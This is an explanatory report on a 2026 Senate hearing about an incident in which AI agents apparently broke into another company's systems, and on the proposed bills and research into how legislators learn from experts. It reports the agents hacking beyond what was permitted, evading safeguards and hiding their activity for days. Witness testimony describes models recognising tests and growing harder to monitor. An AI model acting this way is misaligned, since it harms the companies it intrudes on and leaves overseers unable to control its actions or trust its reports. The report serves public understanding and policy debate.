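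Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont arranged a private briefing for 16 September, open to senators of both parties. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists the planned speakers as Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI; Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute; and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the Hugging Face breach. No AI company was due to speak, whereas company heads had been prominent at the Senate's closed forums in 2023. Stan wrote the article six days before the planned date, so it does not show whether the briefing took place, who attended or what senators learned.

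### The hearing of 30 September

Hawley now chaired a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee responsible for disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census. On 30 September it held a hearing titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". The Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026) lists five witnesses. An American company had built and launched the agents, though the title sounds like defence against an outside enemy. Altman declined to attend, and OpenAI said it had received the invitation only the previous Friday.

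In written testimony, Painter said policymakers need factual information about "what we have actually observed from AI systems" (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter, 2026). The testimony covers the incident, patterns across the industry and ways to anticipate further cases. Painter also called for companies to disclose more about their models' abilities and about incidents, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026).

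Kokotajlo, who now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used the incident to argue about what might come next. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, said that OpenAI and Anthropic were racing to build superintelligence by automating AI research, and that AI already wrote almost all the code at such companies. If AI did the rest of the research, people would be like a board of directors for a company "composed entirely of AIs", and would depend on the AI's explanations of what was happening. Each generation of AI would then train the next, and a goal that nobody wanted could pass from one to another without a person noticing.

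Kokotajlo gave three reasons why misalignment would become harder to detect:

- AI systems increasingly recognise when people are testing them, so good behaviour in a test says less about how they will behave elsewhere.
- Researchers are losing the ability to follow a model's reasoning by reading what it writes while it works on a problem.
- AI is becoming better than people at hacking, so a misaligned system may be able to cover up the evidence.

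Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, supported this from his own work. When Ruben Gallego of Arizona asked how far AI was from communicating in a form that people could no longer clearly interpret, Hobbhahn answered "minus 12 months". Researchers had already seen an OpenAI model whose reasoning was partly not in English and not fully understandable. Hobbhahn knew of no reliable technical solution and thought training another model to translate would be "very brittle".

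Kokotajlo put the chance of automating AI research by the end of 2028 at about 50 per cent. This was a personal guess, and he soon moved the date earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) reported that all its authors thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. The incident is good evidence that present agents can pursue unwanted goals, but much weaker evidence about that timetable or about whether alignment methods will improve in time.

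Kokotajlo also wanted Congress to require companies to be more open. There had been several incidents, at least one of which had seriously compromised OpenAI's own systems, but the company had let METR investigate only one, with six days on its premises. He compared this to investigating one death at Jurassic Park without being allowed to ask about the other escaped dinosaurs. LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, reports that Kokotajlo wanted outsiders to see companies' incident logs and how they divided computing power between safety and other research.

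His second proposal was to cut the share of computing power that companies devote to AI research and development from about half to perhaps 10 per cent. That would reduce the computing power for this research by four-fifths. The effect would fade as companies bought more chips. Unless the limit was tightened, a company that increased its total computing power fivefold would have as much for research as it had before the cut.

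Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security firm Dragos testified about misuse. An attacker had used AI against a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, and failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. A teenage hacker had told Congress in 1983 that many computer owners never changed theirs. Gaudette's evidence was useful for protecting American utilities, but it concerned a person using AI as a tool, so the hearing covered both human misuse and AI acting on its own under the name "rogue AI".

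### Hawley's case for liability

Hawley's main concern was who should pay for damage. "If you break it, you pay for it," he said. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports his view that AI agents are products and that their makers should be responsible if, for example, they build an agent recklessly and it crashes a hospital's emergency room. LaCasse reports that Hawley was unsure AI would lead to human extinction but was deeply worried about attacks by agents. Hawley also rejected AI companies' request for an exemption from competition law.

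Hawley had used the same argument before the incident. In September 2025 he held a hearing with parents who said chatbots had harmed their children, according to his office's *ICYMI* (2025). Two weeks later he and Richard Durbin introduced a bill to classify AI systems as products. In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), also from his office, he compares AI to a defective toy car that injures a child. In 2026 he applied the argument to agents that broke into computers.

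The toy car comparison is practical because a court can hold a company responsible for a dangerous product without deciding whether the machine wanted anything. It also contradicts the view that machines only do what they are told, since the company may have to pay even if no operator gave a bad order. But Hobbhahn and Kokotajlo were warning about systems that might hide their defects, which a toy car can't do.

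Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, explained that states' ordinary rules on negligence and defective products might already apply, as might the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Criminal law was harder to apply, because hacking offences usually require proof of intent. OpenAI's staff apparently did not intend to enter Hugging Face's computers, and a court cannot convict an agent, because it is not a person. The members of Congress who wrote the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 assumed that the intruder would be human. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) also found no clear answer in existing law.

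Ohm suggested amending the 1986 Act to let people sue developers and users whose agents attack computers. For death, serious injury or damage to critical infrastructure, he asked Congress to consider strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm even if it was careful. Hawley's planned bill was less strict. It covered reckless design by developers and reckless deployment by users, so a victim would have to show that the company had ignored a serious risk. The best evidence of that would probably be in the company's own files.

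Liability also depends on somebody discovering the harm. Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that companies might never report many incidents. If a company's agents caused $100 million of damage in each of four incidents and only one became public, the company would pay $100 million for $400 million of damage and have too little reason to prevent the next incident. Mandatory reporting would help with this, but not with a disaster that cost more than the company was worth or left nobody to sue.

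The courts may settle some of this before Congress does. The day before the hearing, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. The group asked for an order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems. OpenAI called the case "completely without merit" but acknowledged that the breach was serious.

### The China argument against safeguards

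Several senators accepted that agents were dangerous but feared that restrictions would help China. Gary Peters of Michigan, who in 2017 had raised adversaries' lack of scruples about autonomous weapons, said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place". Joni Ernst of Iowa wanted better safeguards but no pause, because "we're not going to see China pause". Rick Scott of Florida said repeatedly that the Chinese Communist Party wanted to destroy the American way of life.

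Gallego doubted the premise. He asked why China's government, which had severely restricted the internet and social media, would allow "AI rogue agents to go crazy" in its own economy. Those restrictions are a good reason to expect China to want control of AI agents, but wanting control does not guarantee it. OpenAI's agents attacked another company even though OpenAI did not want them to.

The disagreement partly depends on which danger a senator has in mind. A faster American programme may reduce the danger of Chinese spying or a Chinese military advantage, but if nobody can control the most capable systems, winning the race means being the first to build one. Peters and Ernst could answer that a slower United States would face both dangers, with China building the uncontrollable system. Kokotajlo thought slowing the American companies would also slow China's progress. If he is right, a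 pause would do less harm than Ernst feared, but the senators had no agreed estimate of the effect.

Scott's statement about China does not address the break-in, though it may be true. Responding to loss of control by mentioning only a foreign rival is an example of the outside-threat view. Peters and Ernst avoided this mistake because they discussed the cost of safeguards without denying the need for them.

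### Members' language in 2023 and 2026

In May 2023 Blumenthal suggested that Altman's warning about human extinction might be about jobs. His letter of September 2026 describes agents that set out to evade safeguards and a newer model that was "even less auditable and more prone to deception". In it he explains the danger without invoking a conscious machine or a foreign enemy. The letter passes the test of restatement more clearly than anything he said at the 2023 hearings, where he spoke of a device "programmed" to resist being turned off.

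Hawley also changed between 2023 and 2026. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, the only document he submitted for the record in July 2023 was a newspaper article about the workers who cleaned up ChatGPT. In his September 2026 letter to Altman, he cited experts' warnings of existential risk, including those of three Anthropic researchers who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. He was more doubtful about extinction at the hearing. His language about products fits the incident but does not explain why the agents acted as they did.

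An actual break-in apparently created more urgency than three years of argument. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Ted Lieu of California and Nathaniel Moran of Texas proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, and six House members from both parties proposed compulsory security audits, as Reuters reported in *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). In August Lieu said Congress had to pass the kill switch bill "this year" because models were already hacking companies, according to Representative Lieu's office (2026). By mid-September Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

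But people had argued for such measures before the disclosure. Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced that bill, which names loss of control as a risk, ten months earlier. It had little support. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists two cosponsors and no recorded action after the bill's referral to committee. The idea of a kill switch also predated the disclosure. In July 2023, Russell had asked senators to require one for systems that broke into other computers, and a break-in of that kind happened three years later. The Privacy Act of 1974 had a similar history.

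Other developments in those months make it uncertain how much credit the incident deserves. In April, House members had worried about Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company had limited to selected customers because of its hacking ability. Models were also improving, and more researchers were speaking publicly. But the incident did remove the objection that an AI company's agents would never attack an outside company unless a person told them to.

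### Critics of the alarm

On 14 September, President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, September 2026, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...*). His remark concerned extinction and did not dispute the break-in, which OpenAI had admitted. Two weeks later Trump hosted AI executives who signed safety commitments that he described as "morally binding". Kim replied at the hearing that Congress could not rely on voluntary promises. In November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China (Reuters, November 2026, *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*).

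Moody objects to the word "rogue" because it treats software like a person and hides other important issues. The criticism is fair, since a rogue is someone who chooses to break rules. The word therefore encourages the hostile-machine view and may distract people from the company that ran the test. However, Moody does not conclude that the danger is imaginary, and the same article reports that increasingly worried researchers want AI development to slow down.

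Atkinson and Trump may be right that AI will not kill everyone. Qualified people still disagree about that, and the break-in does not resolve the disagreement. It does contradict the narrower belief that existing safety practices were enough to contain the most capable models, as Branch (2026) argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*.

### Whether the bills fit the testimony

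The witnesses had described capable agents that pursue unwanted goals and hide the fact. The main bills define their subjects in quite different ways.

| Bill | Sponsors | What it targets | Fit with the testimony |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025 | Hawley and Blumenthal | "Adverse AI incidents", including loss of control | Names the danger, among several others |
| AI Kill Switch Act, July 2026 | Lieu and Moran | Developers' ability to stop a model | Works once somebody has noticed the problem |
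| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Sanders and Casar | Superintelligent AI and its "precursors" | Depends mainly on ability, not on goals |
| AI Agent Accountability Act, October 2026 | Hawley and Murphy | Hacking by AI agents | Covers the harm whatever caused it, but mostly afterwards |

The AI Risk Evaluation Act would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI. Its definition of an adverse incident includes loss of control, use by foreign adversaries, and serious damage to civil liberties, competition or labour markets. Putting such different risks in one definition may help the bill win votes, and one testing programme could examine several of them, but officials would have to decide which to test for first.

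The Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to shut down, slow or suspend their models. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so. The bill would also require companies to report incidents and keep forensic records, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). Those records may matter more than the kill switch, because OpenAI's agents spent days hiding what they were doing, and no one would shut down a model over a problem they hadn't noticed.

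Hawley and Chris Murphy of Connecticut proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act just after the hearing. It would make developers and operators civilly and criminally liable when their agents hack computers, as Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*. The bill closely fits the July break-in, but it would not cover an agent that deceived its developer without hacking a computer.

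The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, sponsored by Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, goes furthest. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal department for AI. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...*, in the libertarian magazine Reason (November 2026), argues that the ban would reach systems already in use. An opinion article in the progressive outlet Common Dreams agrees with the sponsors' concern but argues that Congress should regulate what agents may do as well as how intelligent they are.

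That criticism is consistent with the testimony. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were not superintelligent, so a law that applied only to superintelligence would not have covered them, though the list of precursors might cover some such systems. The ban makes more sense as a response to Kokotajlo's forecast. If people cannot control a superintelligent system or tell from tests whether it is aligned, a limit on ability is easier to justify than a rule about goals that nobody can measure.

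IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, thought there might be a remote possibility that Congress would pass an AI safety law before the November election. The superintelligence ban had not become law by early December, when Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech (*Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, Newsweek, December 2026). In November, Casar had named a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, as a priority for the next Congress. Recursive self-improvement means AI building better AI, the step Kokotajlo had warned about. Lawmakers drafting the ban would have to decide how much of the research a person must still do at companies where AI already writes almost all the code.

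## What has been measured about how legislators learn from experts

Members of Congress spoke about AI differently in 2026 than in 2023, but comparing the two dates cannot show why. An experiment that randomly assigns legislators different messages can give better evidence, but few researchers have tried this with AI. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, note that surveys of the public and of AI experts are becoming regular, while studies of politicians remain scarcer. There seems to be no published experiment on whether testimony at a congressional hearing corrects a member's mistaken belief. The nearest evidence comes from state legislators, records of who testifies, and members of the public.

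### Stories and expert information in legislators' inboxes

In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff ran an experiment with a nonpartisan AI think tank (*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, 2024). They sent each of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States one of six emails, chosen at random. Some emails told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit or the growing competition between the United States and China. Others offered neutral expert information with a fact sheet. The control email gave only basic information about the think tank. All the emails invited the legislator to a webinar on AI that December.

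Legislators who were emailed a story were 30 per cent more likely to engage than the control group, which received a basic email. Expert information worked about as well as a story. The increase is relative, so if 100 in every 1,000 legislators had responded to the basic email, about 130 would have responded to a story. Emails about ethics did as well as emails about the economy and foreign rivals among legislators of both parties.

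Schiff and Schiff counted clicks on the story or fact sheet, clicks to register for the webinar, and attendance. These measure attention, which in some cases may have been an aide's. Nobody asked the legislators afterwards what they believed. Someone who read about Williams could have concluded that police should check a computer's matches properly, or only that the software needed more photographs. The story about China also attracted attention, so a good story can lead a legislator towards the outside-threat view as easily as away from it.

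Legislators in legislatures with more staff and money engaged much more, as did those in states that had not yet passed a law on AI. The experiment also took place a year before ChatGPT was released, when an email about AI was more novel than it is now.

Adam Zelizer's experiment came closer to measuring persuasion. In the Niskanen Center interview *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, Zelizer describes preparing briefings on 16 real bills while working for a caucus, a group of legislators with a shared interest, in a Southern state. Zelizer briefed about 75 legislators on four randomly chosen bills each, then compared the roughly 19 legislators briefed on each bill with colleagues who had not heard about it. The briefings made legislators more willing to support the bills. The Niskanen Center also reports that lawmakers take cues from their best-informed colleagues and follow them when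 those colleagues change position. A witness who convinces one knowledgeable member may therefore influence several others. But Zelizer worked for the legislators' own caucus, as few witnesses do, and a legislator can support a bill without understanding the problem behind it.

### Who testifies and what they supply

An expert needs an invitation to testify at a committee hearing. *How Are Politicians Informed?*, by Ban, Park and You, covers 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 congressional hearings from 1960 to 2018. Government officials made up 25 per cent of the witnesses, people from corporations 9 per cent, and people from universities and think tanks a little over 8 per cent.

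The mix of witnesses at House hearings on legislation depended partly on whether the committee already had a bill. Committees without one invited larger shares of officials, researchers and corporate witnesses, while those with one called more witnesses of more kinds, and larger shares from unions, trade associations and membership groups. Ban and colleagues explain that a chair who has not yet taken a position has reason to look for expertise, but a chair with a bill needs to know who will support or oppose it. The pattern fits the strong presence of technology companies that Leach found at the Senate's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024, several of which explored the subject without a particular bill.

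Party politics also affects who testifies. When the president belonged to the other party, officials' share of witnesses fell by 2.6 percentage points, and researchers' share rose by about 2 points from an average of about 9 per cent. Officials' share fell on the subjects the president cared about most. After the Office of Technology Assessment closed in 1995, researchers' share fell by at least 24 per cent, relative to other committees, at the two House committees that had relied most on the office. Congress cut committee staff at the same time, which may explain part of the drop. In a later book, *Hearings on the Hill*, Ban, Park and You argue that close competition for control of government gives party leaders and interest groups more opportunity to decide what legislators hear.

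The researchers also estimated how much "analytical" information each kind of witness gave in House hearings from 1997 to 2016. They defined this as claims about a policy that evidence could disprove, as opposed to anecdotes and personal experience. To estimate it, they counted keywords associated with reasoning and with requests for information. Among witnesses, officials and researchers used the highest proportion of these keywords, and private citizens and religious representatives used the lowest.

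A typical witness spoke 1,923 words, and an official used only about 32 more of the keywords than a private citizen. Keyword counts measure a witness's vocabulary, not accuracy. "Our analysis indicates that testing will eliminate the risk" would probably score higher than "The screen showed two missiles and there weren't any", although the second is the accurate one. Ban and colleagues did not measure what members learned from either kind of witness.

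### What state committees wrote about AI

*Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) found that 31 states had appointed committees or task forces on AI and that 18 had published reports. It compared the risks in these reports with a catalogue of more than 700 risks from 65 research documents.

| Risk | Research documents that mention it | State reports that mention it |
|---|---|---|
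| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 48% | 0% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 13% or 16% |
| Loss of human agency | 33% | 5% |
| Over-reliance and unsafe use | 32% | 27% |
| False or misleading information | 37% | 44% |
| Lack of transparency | 33% | 50% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 17% | 50% |

Migineishvili and colleagues give the state figure for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm as 13 per cent in their text but 16 per cent in their table. The table is probably right, because three reports out of 18 make 16.7 per cent and no whole number of reports makes 13 per cent.

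They used a chi-squared test to check whether the overall difference could be due to chance. The test assumes that both groups of documents mention the risks in the same proportions. In an invented example with only two risks, the research papers mention weapons 50 times and bias 50 times, while the state reports mention weapons 10 times and bias 40 times. Weapons make up 40 per cent of all mentions, so if the proportions were the same, about 20 of the reports' 50 mentions would be of weapons, but only 10 are. The test squares the gap between the actual and expected count for each risk in each group, divides it by the expected count and adds up the results. A large total is evidence that the two groups mention the risks in different proportions.

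The total for the real documents was 40.04. If there were no underlying difference, a total at least that large would occur about 1.5 per cent of the time. This probability is uncertain because the calculation treats every mention as independent, although a single 100-page report may mention many risks.

The test compares the overall pattern, so it does not establish the difference in each row of the table. Five of the 24 risks had gaps that passed the fairly lenient threshold used to identify which risks were responsible (the first three rows of the table and the last two), but chance alone could push about four or five past it. Readers can be fairly confident that state committees and researchers emphasise different risks, but less confident about any one percentage.

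A gap also does not show that legislators were mistaken. Migineishvili and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven because the research documents were meant specifically to classify the risks of AI, while many committees had to advise on state services, jobs and schools. A committee reporting on chatbots in a benefits office has little reason to discuss biological weapons. Leaving out a risk is also different from rejecting it, and the researchers did not interview committee members. Nearly all the reports date from 2023 to 2025, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The percentages measure how often people wrote about a risk, not how likely it is.

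None of the 18 reports mentioned misalignment, which is still striking because both companies and universities were advising the committees. New Jersey's committee heard from 35 outside participants, including 19 from industry, 11 from universities and three from civic groups. Several states also sensibly recommended keeping a "human in the loop", but only about a quarter of the reports warned that people may rely on the machine too much. A legislator who read only the others could easily conclude that a human check is enough.

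### Briefings in the British Parliament

People who brief legislators can describe misunderstandings that a count of clicks or keywords would miss, though they are reporting on their own work. ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, began meeting British lawmakers individually in late 2024. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) estimates that 80 to 85 per cent of them were only somewhat familiar with AI. A staffer called ChatGPT "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" One parliamentarian was sure that a company's board would stop any system that posed an unacceptable risk.

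Some people assumed that an AI system must be conscious or evil to scheme. García Martínez recommends correcting this hostile-machine view briefly before explaining anything else. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez's update covering 140 first briefings up to February 2026, also describes a version of the programmed-obedience view. Parliamentarians were "very surprised" to learn that no engineer had programmed AI systems to deceive users or resist shutdown. The update also quotes an American advocate who met a member of the House in February 2025. The member did not know that people cannot simply read how a language model works.

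ControlAI measures its success in signatures. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza and a co-author, reports that 125 British parliamentarians had signed by 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings. Nearly half of those who were not already supporters signed after a meeting. Both authors belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, and they declare the conflict of interest. They compared the campaign with eight others in Britain and found that it gained parliamentarians at or near the fastest rate. A campaign for a climate bill, for example, had gained about 45 a year.

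The early success rate was one in three, so the briefings may have improved. But García Martínez says that once 40 or 50 lawmakers had signed, those lawmakers began introducing colleagues, who may have been easier to convince. There was no comparison group, and lawmakers chose whether to accept a meeting.

The signatures are even weaker evidence of understanding. By signing the campaign's statement, lawmakers acknowledge that Nobel Prize winners, scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They also agree that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, and call for binding regulation. The statement does not explain how people might lose control, so a lawmaker who imagined a malicious robot could sign it as readily as one who understood misalignment. ControlAI could measure what lawmakers learn by asking them to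 explain the danger in their own words before and after a briefing.

### Wording, messengers and arguments

Critics of the word "rogue" worry that human-like language misleads people about AI. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested a related claim on Americans recruited online between January and May 2026. They edited neutral articles about language models or recommendation systems into two versions each. In one version, nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while in the other, nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". A separate group read unedited articles about catastrophic dangers from AI.

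The researchers analysed answers from 815 people who had passed a reading test. Human-like wording made little or no difference to their views on losing control of AI, responsibility for harm, jobs or safety testing. The articles about danger changed views substantially, which shows that the experiment could detect a change. In a single sitting, a text's argument therefore affected readers more than its wording did. Hou and colleagues leave open whether years of such language have an effect. They also did not test "rogue", which suggests disobedience more strongly than "think", and their readers were not legislators.

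A live event can change opinions too. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the results of identical surveys taken before and after an event at Harvard in March 2026. The event was a talk and two-sided conversation about a book that predicts human extinction from superintelligence. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 per cent. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60 per cent raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the self-described experts, none raised their estimate and 20 per cent lowered it.

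The first result gives witnesses who warn of extinction limited reason for encouragement, even though most members of Congress are newcomers to the subject. The audience had chosen to attend and was already worried, there was no control group, and nobody checked whether the change lasted. A higher estimate is also not necessarily more accurate, and the people who knew most lowered their estimates, if they changed them at all.

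Even specialists may not know the central argument. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI researchers and engineers, of whom only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that a system with almost any goal has reason to keep itself running. Yoshua Bengio's 2023 testimony drew on this idea. The least worried respondents tended to be the least familiar with such ideas. This does not prove that learning the ideas causes worry, since people who are already worried may read more about the subject.

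Practitioners have firm opinions about who should explain AI risk to lawmakers. García Martínez shows lawmakers the list of famous scientists and company heads who signed the 2023 statement on extinction, because an adviser from a campaign group has little authority alone. That reasoning is plausible, but there appears to be no experiment on whether legislators learn more about AI risk from a scientist, a company head or a former employee.

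### Film robots and the correction of false beliefs

*The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) contrasts the malevolent computer of the *Terminator* films with the danger serious writers describe, an AI that is indifferent to people. The distinction is useful, but nobody seems to have tested whether explaining it corrects the belief that a dangerous machine must hate us.

Older experiments on other false beliefs offer some guidance. In 1994 the psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert gave people a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message said that paint and gas cylinders had been in a closet, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. Many readers remembered the correction but still used the cylinders to explain the fire. They did this less often when the correction also gave another cause, such as arson. By analogy, a witness who says only "It isn't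 like the *Terminator*" removes an explanation without giving another.

Timing may also matter. In 2021 Nadia Brashier and colleagues showed people true and false news headlines, and labelled them as true or false before, during or after reading. A week later, the people who had seen the labels after reading were best at telling true headlines from false ones. This gives some support for answering a misconception after a member voices it, and some reason to doubt that García Martínez's advance warning is always better. But each headline was a single claim, so the finding may not apply to a member's picture of a killer robot, which may come from decades of films.

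### Advice for witnesses

The best-supported advice is about gaining access to legislators and getting their attention. Researchers are more likely to be invited before a committee has a bill, so it makes sense for them to introduce themselves to its staff early. A story works at least as well as a fact sheet for getting a legislator to look at the subject. Well-informed members are worth briefing first because their colleagues may follow their lead. Four other recommendations are about helping legislators understand the subject, but no study has tested any of them on members of Congress.

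The warehouse experiment suggests that a replacement explanation helps, so a witness might name the mechanism behind a failure. Of the July break-in, a witness might say, "Nobody told the agents to attack that company. Training had rewarded them for high scores, and they found an unwanted way to get them." This takes about ten seconds to say, which matters when a member's five minutes cover the whole panel.

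The email experiment supports using a documented incident to get attention, but it did not measure understanding. The incident also has to match the danger being described. A criminal's use of AI against a water utility is a good example of misuse but not of losing control of AI.

The headline experiment indirectly supports correcting a misreading at once. At the Senate hearing of May 2023, Richard Blumenthal quoted a warning by Sam Altman and asked him about jobs. Altman answered without saying that the warning had been about extinction. He could have corrected the misreading in one sentence, though nobody has measured whether members resent being corrected in public. A witness can also make the correction later, in a written answer for the record.

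**Experts can supply usable legal text.** The principles that became the Privacy Act of 1974 are a historical example, and García Martínez's experience also suggests that such text is useful. One parliamentarian interrupted a briefing to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" ControlAI has since drafted a bill against superintelligence that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. The law firm adds that such bills very rarely become law. Draft text can help a willing legislator act, but it can't show that the legislator has understood the danger, and a badly drafted clause could write a misconception into law.
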